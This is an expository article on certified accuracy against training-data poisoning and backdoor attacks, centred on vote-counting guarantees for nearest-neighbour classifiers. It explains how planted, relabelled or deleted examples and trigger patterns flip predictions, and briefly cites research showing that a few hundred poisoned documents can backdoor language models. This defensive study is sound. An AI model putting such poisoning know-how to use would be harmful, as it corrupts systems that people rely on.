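# Certified accuracy under training-data poisoning, and how it is computed for nearest-neighbour classifiers

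## Training-data poisoning and nearest-neighbour voting

Certified accuracy measures how well a classifier withstands tampering with the data it learned from. A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A learning algorithm derives the rules for choosing labels from a training set, which is a collection of inputs that are already labelled, so anyone who can alter the training set can alter what the classifier predicts. Certified accuracy is the lowest level to which an attacker can reduce the classifier's accuracy by making a stated number of changes to the training set.

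Accuracy here means test accuracy, the fraction of inputs in a test set that the classifier labels correctly. The test set is a separate collection of labelled inputs that the developers keep out of training. If the classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 test inputs right, its test accuracy is 90%. That figure describes a classifier built from one particular training set. It does not show what the accuracy would have been if someone had added 50 misleading examples to that set before training.

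### Classification by vote

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN) is a simple learning algorithm that represents each input as a list of numbers, so that it can measure the distance between any two inputs. Given a test input, it finds the k closest training examples, where k is a number the user picks, and predicts the most common label among them. The radius-nearest-neighbour classifier (rNN) instead counts every training example within a distance r of the test input. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes both rules as majority votes, in which each neighbour votes for its own label and the label with the most votes wins. The number of votes is always k in kNN, but in rNN it depends on how crowded the region around the test input is, and can range from zero to thousands.

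Adding one training example can change a nearest-neighbour prediction. Suppose k is 3 and the training examples are stars and triangles. The three nearest to the test input are a star at distance 1, a triangle at distance 2 and a star at distance 3, so stars win by two votes to one. An attacker then adds a triangle at distance 2.5, which replaces the star at distance 3 among the three nearest. Triangles now win by two votes to one, although the test input and the original training examples are unchanged. Li, Wang and Wang (2023) draw essentially this picture, without the distances, in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*.

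With rNN and r = 3, the same planted triangle does slightly less harm. It adds a vote without removing any, which leaves two stars against two triangles, so the prediction depends on the tie-breaking rule.

Nearest-neighbour methods are old but still in use. Li and colleagues list commercial video recommendation, document categorisation and anomaly detection as applications, and say the methods are popular because they do not need a demanding model-training stage. Jia and colleagues add that kNN and rNN can come close to the accuracy of neural networks when the inputs are well represented as lists of numbers. Many of these systems take their training data from online repositories or from crowds of paid or volunteer contributors, which gives an attacker a chance to tamper with it.

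### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning is the deliberate modification, addition or removal of training examples to corrupt a classifier's predictions. A modification may change an example's input, its label or both. Some attackers want to lower overall accuracy, and others want wrong predictions on a few chosen inputs. The definition in the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025) covers only insertion and modification. Jia and colleagues also include removal, rightly for nearest neighbours, because removal alone can change a prediction. Deleting the star at distance 1 in the example above would make the fourth-nearest point a voter, and if that point were a triangle, the prediction would flip.

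Adding examples is often the easiest of these to carry out. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that an attacker may need only a user account to add data to a system that learns from its users, but would have to break into the system to change stored data. NIST regards poisoning as difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but it does document cases involving three systems that kept learning from new material after release. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after less than a day of hostile conversation on Twitter. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to try to mislead its spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software, someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to induce a wrong classification.

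An attacker may also need only a few poisoned examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. This evidence concerns neural networks, not nearest neighbours, but it suggests that a defender should state the attacker's budget as a number of examples, since even a small percentage of a large training set can contain enough poisoned examples for an attack.

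The attack in that experiment was a backdoor attack, in which the attacker alters test inputs as well as training data. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image, adds it to some training images and gives those images a chosen label. When the attacker later adds the same square to a test image, the classifier returns that label. Predictions for test inputs without the trigger mostly stay the same, so measuring ordinary test accuracy is unlikely to reveal the attack. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, if the square changes distances enough, a test image with the square will have enough poisoned images among its nearest neighbours to outvote the rest.

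Data poisoning and backdoor attacks both work by changing the training set, and Jia and colleagues use the same mathematics in their proofs for both. Only the test set differs, with clean inputs for data poisoning and inputs that carry the trigger for backdoor attacks.

### What a failed attack proves

An obvious way to test a defence is to poison a clean training set with the best published attacks, train the classifier on it and measure how far its test accuracy falls. A large fall proves that the defence has a weakness. If the accuracy holds up, the experiment shows only that those attacks failed on that data, and some untried choice of examples might have succeeded. Steinhardt and colleagues made this argument in 2017, saying that the space of possible attacks is "near-limitless", so success against a known set of them cannot rule out failure against a new one.

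A year later, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed three attacks that got past a broad range of filtering defences, which had stopped every existing attack they tested. The situation has not changed much since. NIST describes many of the protections now in use as empirical, adopted because they appear to work, and warns that new attack techniques may defeat them. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, likewise say that traditional defences are often specific to one attack or one model.

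Could one simply try everything? In principle, yes, if the attacker's options are finite, but the numbers are hopeless. Li and colleagues count the different training sets that remain after the deletion of at least one and at most n examples from a set of size N:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{N}{i}$$

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. The formula gives 60,000 cases for n = 1, about 1.8 billion for n = 2, and about 36 trillion for n = 3. A computer that checked a thousand cases a second would need more than 1,100 years for n = 3. These counts cover only deletions, and an attacker who can add examples may add any image.

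*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defines a certificate for a single test input as a guaranteed lower bound on how much an attacker must distort the training set before the classification of that input can change. If the certificate is 20 changes, then no set of 20 changes alters the prediction. Because this is proved rather than tested by searching for attacks, it also covers attacks that nobody has found. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and the test input, and has unlimited computing time. Steinhardt and colleagues justify assuming such a strong attacker on the ground that a system should not rely on secrecy, since a determined attacker can often work out how it operates.

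Li and colleagues consider someone who trains a model on data from possibly hostile sources but is confident that at most n examples are bad. A certificate for n changes lets that person use the prediction anyway. The proof covers only attackers who stay within a budget of n changes, and it does not help the person judge whether their confidence was justified.

Guarantees described as "certified" also differ in strength. Steinhardt and colleagues' 2017 bound limits the average loss on test data. It is approximate because it assumes that training and test data closely resemble each other and that outliers among the clean examples have little effect. Levine and Feizi's certificates apply to individual test inputs and need no assumption about where the data came from. Certificates for nearest-neighbour predictions also apply to individual test inputs.

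Li and colleagues compare attack and certification to testing and verification in software engineering, where a test can expose a bug but only a proof can rule one out. Sosnin and colleagues call a certification method sound if every guarantee it issues is true, and complete if it finds a guarantee wherever one exists. Many practical methods are sound but incomplete. When such a method fails to certify a prediction, the prediction may still be safe, but the method is too coarse to prove it. A failed attack doesn't prove safety either, so some predictions have neither a proof of safety nor a known attack against them.

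### Why votes make proofs possible

A proof that covers unknown attacks needs a limit on the effect of one changed training example. Such a limit is hard to establish for a neural network, because training adjusts the network's parameters step by step in response to the examples. As Sosnin and colleagues observe, a poisoned example may influence every parameter of the trained model and hence every later prediction. They analyse this exactly by writing the attacker's options, the whole training process and the final evaluation as one optimisation problem, but so far only for small, linear models.

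Voting can avoid this problem. Levine and Feizi split the training set into separate parts, train one classifier on each part and let the classifiers vote on every test input. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so adding or removing one example affects only one part and therefore only one vote. However badly the affected classifier behaves, even if it does exactly what the attacker wants, it still has only one vote. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) call training many such voters, on separate parts or random samples of the data, the most popular strategy for provable robustness to poisoning.

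Jia and colleagues start from the observation that nearest-neighbour classifiers need no such construction, because their voters are the training examples themselves. In rNN, adding an example adds at most one vote, removing an example removes at most one, and modifying an example can at worst switch one vote from the winning label to a rival. In kNN, the number of voters stays at k. An added example that is close enough displaces one neighbour, and when a neighbour is removed, the next closest example replaces it. Modifying an example may do both, but the net effect is still to replace at most one voter.

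If k is 9 and the vote is eight stars to one triangle, then at worst, one change by an attacker replaces a star with a triangle and makes the vote seven to two. A second change makes it six to three, and a third makes it five to four, so flipping the prediction takes at least four changes. The prediction is therefore safe from every attack of up to three changes, wherever the attacker places the examples and however the attacker found them, provided that k and the way of measuring distance stay fixed. In the earlier example, where stars led by two votes to one, the same reasoning cannot certify the prediction against even one change, because one planted triangle was enough to flip it.

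To get a certified accuracy from this arithmetic, we first need an exact rule for counting the attacker's changes and a precise definition of certified accuracy. We can then certify each prediction, handling ties correctly, and combine the results into one figure for a test set. Finally, we need to check that the proof covers everything the real system does with its training data, and compare the figure with published ones.

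## Counting the attacker's changes

Suppose an attacker changes the label of one training image from "cat" to "dog". That is one change if we count edits, but two if we count removing the old example and adding a new one. Papers on certified accuracy use both counts, and some assume the attacker can make only certain kinds of change. A guarantee against 100 changes can therefore mean different things in different papers.

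### Poisoning size

Jia and colleagues let the attacker modify, add and remove examples in any mixture, and each of these actions counts once. The poisoning size of an altered training set is the smallest number of such actions that turns the original into it. Write D for the original training set, D* for the altered one, vertical bars for the number of examples in a set, and D ∩ D* for the examples that the two sets share. The poisoning size is then

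$$S(D, D^*) = \max\{|D|, |D^*|\} - |D \cap D^*|$$

The same formula appears earlier in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020). Bagging trains many classifiers on random samples of the training set and combines their predictions by vote.

Two examples match only if they have the same input and the same label. To turn D into D*, the attacker must remove the a = |D| − |D ∩ D*| examples that are only in D and add the b = |D*| − |D ∩ D*| examples that are only in D*. A modification removes one example and adds another, so the attacker makes the fewest changes by pairing removals with additions, which takes min(a, b) modifications. The remaining |a − b| changes are plain removals if a is larger and plain additions if b is larger. The total is min(a, b) + |a − b| = max(a, b), which is the formula above.

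Each action gets rid of at most one unwanted example and supplies at most one missing one, so no plan can use fewer than max(a, b) actions.

Suppose a spam filter learns from six labelled emails. The attacker relabels email 1, deletes email 2 and adds a second copy of email 4.

| Email | Original set D | Altered set D* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | not spam |
| 2 | spam | (deleted) |
| 3 | spam | spam |
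| 4 | not spam | not spam (two copies) |
| 5 | not spam | not spam |
| 6 | not spam | not spam |

Both sets contain six examples, and they share four: emails 3, 4, 5 and 6. Email 1 is not shared because its label changed. The poisoning size is therefore 6 − 4 = 2, although the attacker took three actions. Relabelling email 1 and overwriting email 2 with a copy of email 4 would have produced the same set in two. A defender who counts the actions in an access log may therefore overstate the poisoning size but will never understate it. If the attacker also adds a new email 7, D* grows to seven examples and the poisoning size becomes 7 − 4 = 3.

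The second copy of email 4 counts because D and D* are multisets, collections that can contain the same item more than once. If an example occurs three times in D and twice in D*, it contributes two to D ∩ D*. Nearest-neighbour classifiers need this convention because each copy of a training example votes separately. If an attacker plants three identical examples beside a test input, all three vote, but an ordinary set would count them as one addition. A proof that allowed one vote per addition would then be false.

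Levine and Feizi use ordinary sets for Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains one voter on each part of the data. This works because the learning algorithm in their formal setup also takes an ordinary set as input, so it never receives a second copy of a sample. The follow-up paper, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), switches to multisets.

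### Symmetric difference

Both papers measure an attack by the symmetric difference, which is the number of examples that belong to one training set but not the other, or a + b in the notation above. Wang and colleagues point out that this is the smallest number of additions and removals that turns one set into the other. Modification is not a separate action here, so a relabelled or otherwise altered example counts twice, as one removal and one addition. The three-action attack on the spam filter has a symmetric difference of 4, and adding email 7 raises it to 5.

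Writing d for the symmetric difference, we can convert between the counts with

$$S \le d \le 2S$$

This follows because S is the larger of a and b, while d is their sum, and the sum of two non-negative numbers is at least the larger one and at most twice the larger one. We get d = S exactly when a or b is zero, meaning the attacker only added or only removed examples. If a = b, the training set keeps its original size and d = 2S, as happens whenever the attacker only modifies examples. In general, d is 2S minus the absolute change in the size of the training set. For the spam filter with email 7 added, that gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.

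A guarantee for one count implies a guarantee for the other, usually a weaker one. If a prediction is safe for every symmetric difference up to m, it is safe for every poisoning size up to m/2, rounded down. If it is safe for every poisoning size up to e, it is safe for every symmetric difference up to e. For example, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, against a symmetric difference of 9. This covers nine additions but only four modifications. If the attacker can only add examples, the original figure of 9 is more informative, because converting it to a poisoning size of 4 leaves out five additions that the proof covers.

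The better count depends partly on how much each action can damage the classifier. In kNN, any of the three actions can at worst switch one vote from the winning label to a rival, so it makes sense to count them equally, as S does. In rNN, only a modification can do that, so the symmetric difference would match the damage more closely. Jia and colleagues use S for both classifiers, which is valid for rNN but more cautious than necessary if the attacker can only add examples.

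The differences are larger for bagging. Jia, Cao and Gong give separate formulas for attackers who only modify, only add or only remove examples. With a training set of 60,000 examples, random samples of 100, and a winning label 50 percentage points more likely to get a vote than the runner-up, their formulas certify the prediction against 172 modifications, 243 additions or 414 removals. The guarantee against any mix of the three is also 172 changes, because modification is the most damaging.

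### Budgets that allow only some changes

If the attacker can change labels but not inputs, a defender can often prove a much larger guarantee. Levine and Feizi have a second method for this case, which counts each changed label, or label flip, as one change. Because the attacker can't change the inputs, every voter can learn from all of them without their labels, and the method divides only the labels among the voters. On CIFAR-10 it certified half of the test images against 392 label flips, while the general method's symmetric difference of 9 covers only four flips. The larger guarantee does not hold if the attacker can add even one image.

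Rose and Oprea consider an attacker who replaces existing examples but cannot add or remove any. Their budget has four separate limits:

- the number of training examples that the attacker replaces;
- how far the input of each replaced example may move;
- how far its label may move, which in most cases just means whether the label may change at all;
- how far the attacker may alter the test input, as in a backdoor attack.

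Several older budgets are special cases. If the attacker can move training inputs any distance and change labels, but cannot change the test input, it is the modification-only attacker from the bagging paper. If it cannot move the training inputs either, it can only flip labels.

A limit on movement helps only if it is tight. On MNIST, where each pixel has a value between 0 and 1, Rose and Oprea could certify against substantially more poisoned images when each could move by a distance of at most 1. With a limit of 2, the guarantee was almost the same as with no limit, even though an attacker can cover that distance by turning only four black pixels white. The vote-counting argument for nearest neighbours holds wherever a modified example lands, so it does not use such limits. It also does not need the fourth limit, as long as the test inputs being examined already carry the trigger.

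Removal is the only action in the budget that Li and colleagues use for their testing method. They start from a training set T that may already contain poisoned examples, and consider every set that remains after deleting at most n of them:

$$\Delta_n(T) = \{T' \mid T' \subset T \text{ and } |T \setminus T'| \le n\}$$

Here T \ T' is the collection of deleted examples. A prediction has n-poisoning robustness if all these smaller sets lead to the same label as T. If the attacker only added examples, and at most n of them, one of the smaller sets is the clean original, so a robust prediction is the one the clean data would have given. However, deleting a relabelled example does not bring back the correctly labelled version, and deletion cannot restore examples the attacker removed. The budget therefore measures whether the prediction would survive throwing the bad examples out, which is slightly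 different from what S covers. With k fixed, a guarantee for poisoning size n implies n-poisoning robustness, because S allows deleting up to n examples.

For each of the five budgets, the table shows how many changes of each kind a guarantee for 10 covers, starting from the training set used in the proof. "None" means the guarantee alone implies nothing about that kind of change.

| Guarantee for | Additions only | Removals only | Label flips only | Any modifications | Any mixture, counted by S |
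|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning size up to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Symmetric difference up to 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Up to 10 label flips | none | none | 10 | none | none |
| Removal of up to 10 examples | none | 10 | none | none | none |
| Replacement of up to 10 examples, with no limits on movement | none | none | 10 | 10 | none |

### Counting backwards from the data in hand

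In experiments, researchers assume the training set is clean and ask what an attacker could do to it. A company with a working system usually has a training set that may already be poisoned, and wants to know what the system would have predicted if trained on the clean version.

Poisoning size is symmetric, meaning S(D, D*) = S(D*, D), because swapping D and D* in the formula changes neither the larger of the two sizes nor the number of shared examples. Each of the attacker's changes can also be undone with one change. A removal undoes an addition, an addition undoes a removal, and a modification undoes another modification. So if an attacker made at most e changes to the clean set, the clean set is within e changes of the training set we have. A guarantee computed from the set we have for poisoning size e therefore shows that the clean set would have given the same prediction, even though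 we don't know which changes the attacker made.

The symmetric difference also has this property, but budgets that allow only additions or only removals do not. If an attacker could only add examples, the defender needs a guarantee against removals, so the set Li and colleagues use contains only datasets formed by deleting examples.

The distance between the two training sets is symmetric, but the size of the guarantee may differ, because the votes around a test input can be closer in one set than in the other. A proof from the set in hand can still cover an attack that continues. Suppose that set contains at most 3 changes, and the proof covers up to 10 further changes to it. The prediction is then safe for every training set within 7 changes of the clean one, because undoing the first 3 and making 7 others takes at most 10.

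### Choosing a budget

A defender cannot use these formulas to estimate how many changes to expect. The estimate has to come from how the data were collected, and above all from who could change them and in what ways.

With open submission, outsiders can add examples but cannot change or delete anyone else's, so poisoning size and symmetric difference are the same. The budget is the number of examples the attacker could have submitted. If the defender thinks an attacker might control 20 accounts, and each account can submit 10 examples, the budget is 200. If each account can submit 10 examples per day, the budget reaches 6,000 after 30 days, so a budget that was reasonable at launch may soon be too small. If users can also edit or delete their own submissions, the defender should use S for all the records those users control.

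A label-flip budget is appropriate for crowdsourced labelling if the organisation supplies the inputs and the workers only choose labels. One worker who labels 300 images can then flip at most 300 labels. If the organisation collects three labels for each image and keeps the majority, a single dishonest worker can flip a label only when another worker also gets it wrong. But if the workers also supply the images, this is open submission, and a guarantee that covers only label flips is not enough.

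An attacker who breaks into the stored data can make every kind of change, so the defender needs S or the symmetric difference. The defender also needs some reason to think the attacker stopped at a particular number, since write access alone sets no limit. A random check of stored examples against the original sources could provide such a reason. If an attacker had altered or added 300 of 60,000 stored examples, a check of 1,000 chosen at random would miss all of them less than 1% of the time, so a check that finds nothing supports a budget of about 300 for alterations and additions. This check can't detect removals, because deleted examples are no longer in the store. To detect those, the defender would have to sample from the original sources and look for the examples in the store.

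It is best to report any attack budget as an absolute count, together with the size of the training set. Proofs based on votes use the count, which is also closer to what the attacker has to do. Percentages can hide the count. Rose and Oprea report results by the percentage of the training set that is poisoned, and 0.5% means 300 images on the full MNIST set but only 65 on the subset of ones and sevens, which has 13,007 training images.

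The training-set size matters because it determines what share of the data the attacker would need to control. Jia and colleagues highlight results for 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10, about 1.7% and 1% of the training sets. Class sizes are also worth reporting when the classes are small. Levine and Feizi certified half of their test images against a symmetric difference of 20 on a set of German traffic signs, compared with 9 on CIFAR-10. The traffic-sign set has 39,209 training images in 43 classes, or about 912 per class, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class. The certified attack sizes are therefore about 2.2% of an average traffic-sign class and 0.2% of a CIFAR-10 class, a much wider gap than between the raw counts.

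## Certified accuracy as worst-case test accuracy

With the attacker's budget fixed at e changes, we can ask how far test accuracy could fall. Suppose we trained a classifier on every training set within e changes of the original D and measured each one on the same test set. The lowest accuracy we found would be the certified accuracy. In slightly simplified notation, Jia and colleagues define it as

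$$CA(e) = \min_{D^*:\; S(D, D^*) \le e} \; \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbb{1}\left[M(D^*, x_i) = y_i\right]$$

The test set contains t examples, and the i-th has input x_i and true label y_i. M is the learning algorithm, and M(D*, x_i) is the label its classifier gives to x_i after training on D*. The bracket equals 1 if that label is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the sum divided by t is the ordinary test accuracy after training on D*. The minimum is the lowest such accuracy among all sets D* with a poisoning size of at most e. This lowest value always exists, even if there are infinitely many such sets, because accuracy can only be 0, 1/t, 2/t and so on up to 1.

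M covers the whole procedure, including the choice of k or r, the distance measure and the tie-breaking rule. It must produce the same classifier every time it runs on the same data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) explicitly require this in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, because a prediction that varies from run to run can change without any attack.

CA(0) is the clean accuracy, since D is the only training set within poisoning size zero of D. As e increases, the attacker keeps every option it had and gains new ones, so CA(e) never rises.

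### One poisoned set for all test examples

The minimum is outside the sum, so the attacker has to choose a single D* for all test examples. If the attacker could choose a new D* for each test example, averaging the results would give a different number.

Suppose an rNN classifier has two labels, star and triangle, and ties go to star. The test set has two inputs, A and B, both with true label star. Each has two training examples labelled star and one labelled triangle within distance r. A and B are more than 2r apart, so no training example can vote on both. The attacker may make one change to the training set.

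| The attacker's change | Votes at A (star–triangle) | Votes at B (star–triangle) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2–1 | 2–1 | 100% |
| Relabel a star near A | 1–2 | 2–1 | 50% |
| Relabel a star near B | 2–1 | 1–2 | 50% |
| Replace a star near A with a triangle near B | 1–1 | 2–2 | 100% |

To break a prediction, the attacker must remove a star and add a triangle near the same input, which uses the whole budget. One change can break A or B but not both, so the lowest possible accuracy is 50% and CA(1) = 1/2. If we instead examine each input separately and count only those that no single change can break, we get 0.

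Jia and colleagues describe the same situation in general terms, with a separate count of 0 and a true value of 1/2. The separate count can never be too high:

$$\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \min_{D^*} \mathbb{1}\left[M(D^*, x_i) = y_i\right] \;\le\; \min_{D^*} \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbb{1}\left[M(D^*, x_i) = y_i\right]$$

Both minimums are taken over the same sets D*. Under any one of these sets, each test example scores at least as well as under its own worst set, so the average score is at least the average of the examples' worst scores. This holds for the D* with the lowest accuracy, and that accuracy is the right-hand side.

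The difference can be large. With 10,000 test inputs like A and B, each more than 2r from the others, one change still breaks only one prediction, so CA(1) is 99.99%, while the separate count is still 0. If all the test inputs were copies of A, the two numbers would be equal.

The separate count is still useful when the attacker has one target. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) describe a loan applicant who poisons a lender's data to get one application approved. Levine and Feizi state that their certified accuracy assumes an attacker who can use the budget separately for each test sample, so it gives the share of inputs that would each stay correct even if the attacker used the whole budget on that input. A lender concerned with the overall quality of its decisions needs CA(e) instead. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues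 (2024) point out in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* that a model usually trains once and then serves all test points, so the attacker gets only one choice of poisoned data.

Chen and colleagues calculate the joint figure for bagging, in which many classifiers trained on samples of the data vote on each prediction. They use a solver to find the largest number of predictions that one set of changes can flip, assuming that the attacker fully controls any voter whose sample contains a changed example. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. To save time, they split the test set into groups, find the worst case for each group and add up the losses. The resulting accuracy is a valid lower bound, but a cautious one, because the attacker gets a fresh budget for every group. In the example with 10,000 inputs, groups of one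 give a bound of 0%, groups of ten give 90% and groups of a hundred give 99%. Joint certification for rNN uses groups in a similar way.

### Exact values, lower bounds and attacks

Researchers use "certified accuracy" for both the exact minimum defined above and a provable lower bound on it. Jia and colleagues define the minimum and then plot lower bounds on it. Levine and Feizi apply the term to the share of test examples that are correctly classified and individually certified, which is also a lower bound. Most published curves show lower bounds. If such a curve shows 60% at e = 100, no attack with 100 changes can push accuracy below 60%, but the true minimum may be higher, such as 80%.

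An attack limits the minimum from the other side. Anyone who carries out an attack within the budget has produced one of the sets D* in the definition, and the lowest accuracy over all of them cannot exceed the accuracy on that one. Writing L(e) for a proved lower bound and A(e) for the accuracy left after some actual attack, we have

$$L(e) \le CA(e) \le A(e)$$

For example, Steinhardt and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Adding 3% poisoned data raised its test error from 12% to 23%, so its worst-case accuracy at that budget is at most 77%, and no later proof can certify more. They also added 30% poisoned data to the training set of a classifier that told handwritten ones from sevens. An idealised defence knew the true centre of each class and discarded training examples far from it. None of their attacks on this defence pushed the error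 above 4%, and their approximate upper bound on the error was 7%, so the gap between the two is small. A realistic defence has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, and with such a defence the same amount of poisoned data raised the error to 40%.

If L(e) and A(e) are far apart, we cannot tell whether the proven bound is too loose or the attack too weak. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that methods that give only lower bounds are tighter for some models than for others, so a model with a higher lower-bound curve may just be easier to analyse.

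### What an exact value costs

So far, the gap between A(e) and L(e) can be closed completely only for small problems. Sosnin and colleagues solve their optimisation problem with a mixed-integer solver, a program that finds optimal solutions to problems involving yes-or-no choices. Here, those choices include whether the attacker changes each training example. As it runs, the solver tracks the most damaging attack found so far, which gives A(e), and a proved limit on the damage any attack could do, which gives L(e). If the solver has found an attack that causes 12 errors on 40 test examples, and has proved that no attack causes more than 15, then CA(e) is between 62.5% and 70%. When A(e) and L(e) are equal, CA(e) is known exactly.

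Their hardest reported classification test used 100 training points, 40 test points and a model with a single linear layer. With an hour per problem, the solver proved exact results only for budgets of up to five label flips. Larger budgets are harder partly because the number of options grows quickly, from about 4 million ways to flip between one and four of 100 labels to about 1.3 billion ways to flip between one and six. For larger budgets, the solver still returned a valid lower bound when time ran out. On the same problems, earlier methods that only give lower bounds certified an accuracy of 0%, which the researchers attribute to the small datasets. The exact results apply to just one random starting point for training and one order of the data.

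Sabanayagam and colleagues get exact results for label flips differently, using the fact that an infinitely wide neural network, trained with a suitable loss, behaves like a support vector machine, a classifier whose trained state satisfies a known set of equations and inequalities. A solver can search over the attacker's possible labels while enforcing these conditions, without following training step by step. The problem grows with the number of labelled examples, so they apply the method to graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network from their links and features and often have few labels.

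For one such model, on a small social network, a single flipped label cut accuracy by 50%. For most designs, worst-case accuracy levelled off over a middle range of budgets. Lower bounds could not have established this, because a flat stretch might come from the proof method rather than the model. For finite-width networks, however, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the network is wide enough.

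Gupta and colleagues study a single test input and a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. They look for the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and gives the test input the label the attacker wants. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, which rules out a fast general method unless a long-standing conjecture in computer science is false. They therefore compute lower and upper bounds on the number.

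The lower limit comes from splitting the training set into parts, solving each part exactly and adding the results. This is valid because a classifier that fits the whole altered set must also fit each part. The upper limit comes from adding many copies of the test input with the attacker's label, training a classifier, and counting the original labels it gets wrong. On a census dataset with 80,136 training examples, the lower limit averaged 87 labels and the upper limit 2,542. The lower limit was zero for about 85% of the test inputs, so it guaranteed no robustness for them.

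Even an exact answer to their problem would not be a certificate for a particular learning algorithm. Real learners usually tolerate some errors on their training data, so a prediction may flip after fewer label changes than it takes for a linear classifier to fit every label. Changing the labels identified by the upper limit doesn't guarantee a successful attack either. When the researchers changed those labels in the census data and trained ordinary linear classifiers, the test input received the attacker's label only about a third of the time.

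### Unchanged predictions and correct ones

A certificate for one prediction guarantees that its label will not change. It does not show that the label is right. For accuracy we also need the true label, as in this invented test set of 1,000 examples at some fixed e:

| | Certified not to change | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before any attack | 700 | 200 |
| Wrong before any attack | 40 | 60 |

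The clean accuracy is 90%. 74% of predictions (740) are certified not to change, but 40 of those are certified to stay wrong. Only the 700 in the top left count towards the lower bound on CA(e), which is 70%. Since CA(e) cannot exceed the clean accuracy, the true value is between 70% and 90%.

The 74% is not certified accuracy, because a stable prediction can still be wrong. No poisoning can change the predictions of a classifier that labels every MNIST image "0" whatever its training data, but that classifier would be right only about 10% of the time. Chen and colleagues use "collective robustness" for the number of predictions that an attack leaves unchanged, and "certified accuracy" for those that are also correct.

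An attack sometimes corrects wrong predictions by accident. If every poisoned set that breaks 20 correct predictions also corrects 20 wrong ones, test accuracy does not change. The exact CA(e) includes these corrections, but a count of correct and certified predictions does not, which is another reason the count may be lower than CA(e).

### Test sets, populations and confidence

CA(e) applies to a particular test set, whereas Steinhardt and colleagues bound the average loss over the whole population the data come from. Loss is a numerical penalty for poor predictions, and theirs is at least 1 for every wrong prediction, so their bound also limits the error rate.

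They assume that the average loss on new inputs is close to the average loss on the clean training examples. Since no example has a negative loss, including the poisoned examples can only increase the total. A limit on the total training loss under the worst poisoning is therefore an approximate limit on the loss for new inputs. Levine and Feizi call such guarantees distributional and contrast them with pointwise guarantees, which apply to individual inputs. A hospital with a distributional guarantee might know that at most 7% of its patients will be misclassified, but it could not use the guarantee to identify any patient whose classification is safe.

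If the test examples are a random sample from a population, we can use ordinary statistics to extend a pointwise result to that population. For example, if 60% of 10,000 test examples are correct and certified, the share in the population is probably within one percentage point of 60%. This works because each example passes or fails independently of the others.

The exact CA(e) can depend on the size of the test set, because the attacker in the definition can tailor D* to the particular test examples. With only one test example, CA(e) is either 0 or 1, and its average over many such test sets is the separate count for the population. In a larger test set, the same D* has to cause errors on more examples at once, which is harder, so on average CA(e) rises or stays level as the test set grows. An exact figure from 40 test examples is therefore not directly comparable with one from 10,000, even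 for the same classifier.

Some guarantees also carry a stated chance of being wrong that doesn't come from sampling the test set. Bagging in principle averages over all possible random samples of the training data, but in practice it trains on only some of them and estimates the rest. Jia and colleagues ran it with 1,000 voters and a confidence level of 99.9%. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that unlucky sampling of the training data made the certified figure too high, which the attacker can't influence. It matters whether a confidence level applies to the whole test set or to each prediction. If each of 10,000 predictions had its own 0.1% chance of error, we should expect up to ten false certificates.

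The bounds for kNN and rNN are deterministic, because the votes can be counted exactly and a fixed rule settles ties. Levine and Feizi also get deterministic bounds for neural networks by sorting the training data and fixing the random seeds.

### Test inputs with a trigger

For backdoor attacks, the formula for CA(e) stays the same, but the test inputs carry the trigger. Jia and colleagues put a white square in the bottom right corner of every test image. The square is 5 by 5 pixels on MNIST and 10 by 10 on CIFAR-10. The true labels do not change, so the prediction for an image of a seven with the square is correct only if the classifier still labels it as a seven. The resulting certified accuracy applies to that square in that position, and another trigger would need a new calculation.

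The budget e limits the attacker's changes to the training set, but nothing limits changes to the test input. For an input with a trigger, a certificate proves that the poisoned and clean training sets lead to the same label, but not that the input would have received that label without the trigger. If the square covers the part of the digit that distinguishes a seven from a one, even a classifier trained on clean data may mislabel the digit.

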